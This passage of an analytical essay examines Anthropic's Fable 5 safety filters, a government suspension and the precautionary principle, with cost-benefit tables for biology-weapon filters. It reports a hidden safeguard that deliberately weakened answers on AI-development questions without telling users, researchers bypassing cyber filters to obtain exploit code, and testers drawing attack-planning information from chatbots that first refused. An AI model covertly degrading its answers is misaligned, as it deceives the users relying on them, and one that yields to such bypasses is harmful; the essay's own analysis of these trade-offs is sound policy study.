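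Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that it had wanted to release the model quickly. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust enough to withstand people testing its limits, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false alarms. Willison, a programmer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop blocking this kind of work altogether.

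The hidden safeguard had fewer false alarms, but each one could do more harm because the user might build on a deliberately weakened answer. If they had seen a fallback notice, they could have tried another model. The policy also affected people whose requests the system never flagged, because anyone who got a poor answer about AI development had reason to wonder whether it had been deliberately weakened. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false alarms. It was right to accept them, because having fewer false alarms helps little if users can't tell when one has happened.

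### The export controls

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government cited national security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's filters and gotten the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

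Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, though Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong.

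The government's side is much less well documented. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, mentions only national security concerns, but reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The officials may therefore have been worried about very capable models in general, not just about one bypass.

The order may have been reasonable even if the danger turned out to be small. On 12 June, officials may not have known whether the bypass was narrow or would open up everything the model could do, and a few days' suspension would do little harm compared with a wave of serious cyberattacks. But that argument weakens with time, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. Anthropic had already compared the reported results with other models when it announced the suspension, and the government could have repeated the comparison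 within days. Either officials knew something they haven't made public, or they kept the restriction longer than the known evidence justified.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though the company didn't say how many more.

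According to Anthropic, the new classifier mainly blocks help that people could get from weaker models anyway. It therefore looks like an over-restriction if judged only by the misuse it prevents. But Anthropic had a good reason to add it, because it helped restore access to the whole model. Programmers face more false alarms partly because the classifier also serves to reassure a government, which is a real benefit but separate from stopping attacks.

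### The August update and later models

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The company had rewritten the rules for what the filter should block, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the filter on new examples. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now reach Fable 5. If the reduction applied equally to every kind of question, the 48.6% that Adiniaev and colleagues measured would fall to about 7%, but they haven't repeated their test.

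The company says it moved the filter's boundary to allow more and that the filter also got better at recognising subtle differences. It says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from better recognition.

Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Professional biologists therefore gained much less from the update than patients and students did. Anthropic's examples show why these subjects are difficult. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

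The current model, Claude Fable 5.2, works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns users to expect frequent fallbacks even in routine cybersecurity work. Requests for offensive hacking techniques go to Opus 4.8, while flagged questions about biology or advanced AI development go to Opus 5. The filters also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's question is innocent. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back.

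Anthropic charges customers for biology requests that its filter blocks before the model has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. The company says this is because biology was among the categories with the fewest false alarms as of September 2026, but that depends on what it counts as a false alarm. If Anthropic has decided to block virology, it may count a vaccine researcher's request as correctly blocked, and the researcher pays for that request.

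### Was the trade worthwhile?

If the only alternative was to delay the model, the broad biology filter did little harm. A biologist who got Opus 4.8 in June would have been using it anyway. Programmers and writers, except during the suspension, had a better model about two months before the improved biology filter was ready. The broad filter mainly hurt people whose answers stopped halfway or whose software failed because it had no fallback.

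The broad filter looks worse compared with a third option, releasing Fable 5 in June with the old, narrow biology filter. Students and patients would then have had the better model from the start. Anthropic rejected this option because it no longer trusted the narrow filter to stop a skilled group from getting help with a weapon.

Whether the broad filter was right depends on how much misuse it prevented, and Anthropic has published no estimate. Suppose the filter caused 20 million needless fallbacks, each costing the user 50 cents' worth of time or quality, and a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage. The filter would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an attack by more than one in 10,000. These figures are invented, but Anthropic could count the real fallbacks and estimate what users lost. Nobody could observe such a small change in the chance of an attack, so the filter's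 effect on that chance will always be a matter of judgement.

Anthropic seems to have acted more out of calculation than panic. It tested what the model could do, predicted the false alarms, and narrowed the biology filter once it had a better one. But a company that mainly wanted to avoid blame could have done the same, and Anthropic also had commercial reasons not to wait. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release. The government's motives are even harder to judge because it explained so little. An official might have sent the same letter because of secret evidence of a serious threat or out of fear of being blamed for an attack.

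## When is it right to accept many false alarms?

A filter that blocks thousands of harmless questions can be the right choice if it makes a terrible event less likely. Anthropic defended Fable 5's biology filter in roughly this way, and regulators have made the same argument for decades about chemicals, nuclear power and the climate, usually citing the precautionary principle. The argument is sometimes correct, but it depends on numbers that are hard to find, and people can use it to justify almost any restriction if nobody checks those numbers.

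### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has many versions. Governments adopted a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which countries may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Environmentalists produced a strong one at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the science is unsettled, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

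Under the weak version, a government doesn't have to be nearly certain of a danger before it acts, and hardly anyone disputes that. The strong version lowers the threshold for acting towards zero, however burdensome the precaution.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the strong version of the principle is "paralyzing", an objection he developed in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. A government that closes its nuclear reactors risks more air pollution, and one that keeps them open risks an accident. If any serious risk is enough to forbid a choice, the principle forbids both. Sunstein therefore objects that the principle gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious.

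Cass Sunstein thinks people believe the precautionary principle offers guidance because they look at only one of the risks. Losses feel worse to them than missed gains of the same size, so they give a new drug's side effects more weight than the lives it could have saved. Many also assume that nature is benign, so they see a new technology as dangerous and doing without it as safe.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs reads the strong version as a rule about who has to produce the evidence. A company must research the dangers of its product before anyone gets hurt, but regulators can still consider trade-offs. This avoids the paralysis, because a company can win approval with good evidence, and better evidence helps regulators tell dangerous products from harmless ones. But somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough, which is the same problem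 of where to set the threshold. A cheap old medicine that no company owns may also never get tested.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a much narrower principle. He would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only in special circumstances. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists Gardiner's four conditions:

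- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Steel objects that when all four conditions hold, the choice is so easy that almost any sensible rule would make the same one, so Gardiner's version helps little with harder cases. A biology filter on a chatbot, for example, fails the second condition because attackers sometimes get past it.

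Steel's own answer to Sunstein is that a precaution should be in proportion to the danger. He tests this by asking whether a precaution is consistent, meaning that the level of harm and evidence that justifies it must not also count against it. Suppose a government closes its reactors to avoid any plausible cause of thousands of deaths. If coal replaces them, the same standard rules out the closures, since coal smoke plausibly kills thousands too. The closures may pass the test if wind and solar power replace the reactors instead. Germany's closures would probably have failed, since Jarvis and colleagues estimate that they caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

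The test makes the principle usable, but it can't settle every case. When both choices could be disastrous and the evidence for each danger is about equally good, decision-makers still have to compare the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends giving the worst outcomes extra weight in such comparisons without ignoring the others. For example, a cautious government might treat a 1% chance of disaster as seriously as other people treat a 3% chance. It would accept more false alarms than the ordinary threshold rule allows, but it would still give little weight to a one-in-a-billion danger.

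### Catastrophic harm

People usually justify accepting many false alarms by pointing to the worst thing that could happen. How much that worst case matters depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get bigger. The table shows two invented hazards, each with a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage.

| Damage | Chance, first hazard | Expected loss | Chance, second hazard | Expected loss |
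|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | 2% | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | $1 million | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.00001% | $0.1 million | 0.08% | $800 million |

With the first hazard, the smallest disaster accounts for 90% of the expected loss, so a regulator can safely concentrate on it. With the second, a regulator who dismissed the largest disaster because it has only a 0.08% chance of happening would be ignoring more than half of the expected loss.

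The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change resembles the second hazard. Scientists have little data on extreme warming, which makes it harder to rule out. He put the chance of eventual warming above 20°C at very roughly 1%. He also assumed that people's welfare falls without limit as they approach having nothing to live on. Under these assumptions the expected loss is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the extremes can be badly wrong, but not that the world should spend everything it has on preventing climate change.

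William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite result needs both of Weitzman's assumptions. If the loss from even the worst disaster is finite, the expected loss is finite too. This seems right, since people who drive to work don't treat a small chance of death as infinitely bad. But the expected loss then depends heavily on where the economist caps the damage. Adding one more row to the table, for a $10 trillion disaster, would double the second hazard's expected loss. Climate scientists have also narrowed the range of likely warming since 2009, so Weitzman's 1% now looks high.

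The same argument justifies acting against too many dangers. Robert Pindyck, another economist, pointed out that the world also faces possible pandemics, nuclear terrorism and other catastrophes. If 20 dangers each justified spending 10% of national income, preventing them all would take twice that income. In 2015, Pindyck and Ian Martin showed that governments can't sensibly judge such projects one at a time. It may be best to prevent a few catastrophes and live with the risk of others, even when each would be worth preventing by itself.

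Precautions can also create catastrophic risks. Restricting biology research might prevent an engineered epidemic, but it might also delay the vaccine for a natural one. So although the argument from catastrophe is a good reply to the claim that a danger is too unlikely to matter, it doesn't show that a particular restriction is worthwhile. That depends on how much the restriction lowers the risk and what the same effort could achieve elsewhere.

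### Irreversible harm

Permanent damage gives regulators a separate reason to be careful, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out in 1974. Suppose a new chemical is worth 100 units to the public if it is safe and does 300 units of permanent damage if it isn't, and the chance that it is dangerous is 20%. Selling it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, which is better than banning it permanently. But if a year of testing would show whether it is safe and the delay would reduce the benefit by only 10 units, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72.

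Now suppose the damage is reversible, so that if the chemical proves dangerous, the company can recall it after a year with only 30 units of harm done. Selling the chemical immediately is then worth 74, slightly more than waiting. The extra caution is justified only when the harm is hard to undo and officials expect to learn something.

This argument supports a temporary restriction, and only if somebody does the research and officials act on the results. They may not, since rules are easier to add than to remove. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug to be approved.

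### Were the alleged false alarms really false?

Critics of precaution often list scares that came to nothing. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged cases from published work and interviews and checked each one. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk didn't exist. A later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists the verdict on every case:

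| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

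The US government required a warning label on saccharin because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, but the mechanism later turned out not to matter in people. The other three genuine false alarms were American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease came back. The vaccination and the extra planting were precautions but not restrictions.

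The review is a good reason to distrust the critics' lists of false alarms, which included the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Hansen and colleagues go further and conclude that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle, but their figures don't support that conclusion.

Proving something harmless is very difficult. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. Many of the 32 uncertain cases could therefore be false alarms. If we leave those out, along with the 11 that nobody regulated, four of the remaining 45 cases were false alarms, or 9%. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on every one, the share would be 36 out of 77, or 47%.

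Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers also called some risks real when no harm had been demonstrated. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately high risk estimates as the true values.

The definition also leaves out restrictions that go too far in guarding against a real danger. The list classifies the link between hormone therapy and breast cancer as a real risk, so the FDA's overly broad warnings on vaginal oestrogen don't count as a false alarm. Reviewers who check only whether a danger exists will miss over-restrictions like this.

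The 88 cases came from critics' complaints, not a representative sample of regulations, so nobody can use them to estimate how often regulators raise false alarms.

### A false alarm that may have been worth it

The swine flu vaccination was unnecessary, but officials had good reasons for it. In January 1976, a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and every new strain that scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

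The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner report that the 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half the financial loss from a similar pandemic, spending $135 million on it was worthwhile as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7%. Lawsuits later added roughly $100 million, which raises the threshold to about 12%. Counting the lives at stake would lower the threshold considerably. Ford's advisers had reason to think the chance was higher than that, so the decision to vaccinate was defensible even though the alarm was false.

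A better option may have been to make the vaccine and store it until the disease began to spread, as one member of the advisory committee suggested. That would have spared people the side effects if no epidemic came, but other officials feared they couldn't distribute the doses fast enough if one did.

### Warnings that people ignored

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a report for the European Environment Agency, describes 14 misses, in which governments and companies were slow to deal with a hazard. The first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. A century later, the report forecast that many thousands more Europeans would die of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling the dust, over the next 50 years.

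Harremoës and colleagues note that prevention usually places immediate burdens on people who notice them, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is harder to trace. This is the reverse of the "invisible graveyard" argument about drug regulation. A worker who would die from asbestos 30 years later was just as invisible to officials as a patient who never received a blocked drug. Fear of blame should therefore make regulators too cautious about harms that appear quickly and have an obvious cause, and too relaxed about slow ones.

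The 14 cases show that ignoring warnings can be disastrous, but not how often it is. The editors chose "well-known hazards", so they already knew the warnings were right. They asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions, but Hansen and Tickner say that no suitable ones emerged. For a second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the editor chose topics with advice from colleagues, an advisory board and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that studies environmental and occupational disease. Most of the writers had already worked on the hazard they wrote about.

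Studying cases where the harm occurred is a reasonable way to learn why warnings go unheeded, but it can't show how common false alarms are, just as studying only houses that burned down can't show how often smoke alarms go off without a fire. To estimate how often warnings are correct, researchers would need to take every warning that scientists published in some past year and find out what happened next. Without such a study, there is little basis for Hansen and Tickner's claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses.

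The report's own conclusions are more balanced than that claim. In them, the European Environment Agency wrote in 2001 that the proof a government needs before acting should depend on the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction. The agency also wrote that too much precaution can be expensive. This is close to a verbal statement of the threshold rule.

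### A filter for biological weapons

The threshold rule can show when a chatbot should block biology questions that might help someone make a weapon. It needs a value for C_M, the loss from letting a dangerous request through:

C_M = s × u × D

Here D is the damage an attack would do, u is how much the model's answer raises the chance of a successful attack, and s is the share of malicious users who couldn't get equally good help elsewhere.

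Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that an attack would do $100 billion of damage, an answer raises the chance of an attack by 1 in 100,000, and half of malicious users have no good alternative. C_M is then $500,000. If a false block wastes $10 of an honest user's time, the threshold is 10 / 500,010, so the filter should block any request whose chance of being dangerous is above about 1 in 50,000.

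Suppose also that one biology request in a million is dangerous, and that the filter blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. A blocked request is almost certainly harmless, but its chance of being dangerous is about five times the threshold. The first row of the table shows this case, and each later row changes the assumptions listed in it.

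| Assumptions | Harmless requests blocked per dangerous one | Loss to honest users | Expected harm prevented | Worth running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10,100 | $101,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Dangerous requests are ten times rarer | 101,000 | $1,010,000 | $500,000 | No |
| The answer adds only 1 in 10 million to the chance of an attack | 10,100 | $101,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 95% of malicious users can get the same help elsewhere | 10,100 | $101,000 | $50,000 | No |
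| Ten times rarer, but a fallback costs honest users only 50 cents | 101,000 | $50,500 | $500,000 | Yes |

Changing just one of the base rate, the extra help or the alternatives is enough to change whether the filter is worthwhile. In the last row, a fallback makes the filter worthwhile even though dangerous requests are very rare.

There is little evidence about the real values. The base rate is above zero. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that hundreds of users had asked chatbots about things like making pathogens airborne. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic says it blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Neither report gives the share of all biology questions that are dangerous,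 and some of the people asking may only have been curious.

The extra help also varies by question. An answer about natural selection in giraffes brings nobody closer to a weapon, so the model should give it even to someone with bad intentions. Help with a difficult laboratory step might add a great deal. A filter that treats all biology questions alike will therefore be too strict about the harmless ones if it is strict enough to stop the dangerous ones.

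The size of the disaster matters here as much as it does in Weitzman's argument. If an attack would do $10 trillion of damage, the filter does more good than harm in every row of the table. But anyone who uses that figure should also apply it to the harm the filter might do. Suppose each false block slowed vaccine research just enough to raise the chance of an equally bad natural epidemic by one in a billion. With the starting figures, a false block would then cost $110 instead of $10, and the filter would do about $1.1 million of harm for every $500,000 of harm it prevented.

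As in the mammography example, a filter can be worth running but not worth widening. Suppose a wider version blocks 10% of harmless requests instead of 1%. If it catches 99.5% of dangerous requests instead of 99%, each extra catch comes with 18 million more false blocks. Even at 50 cents per false block, that costs $9 million to prevent $500,000 of harm. But if the narrow filter catches only half of the dangerous requests and the wider one catches 99%, each extra catch comes with about 184,000 more false blocks. Those cost $92,000, so the wider filter is worthwhile. Anthropic's broad filter for Fable 5 is easiest to defend if the old one was that weak against skilled attackers.

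A model can also refuse many honest users and still help a persistent attacker. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), US government testers in 2026 got information they judged usable for planning attacks from four chatbots that had at first refused to help.
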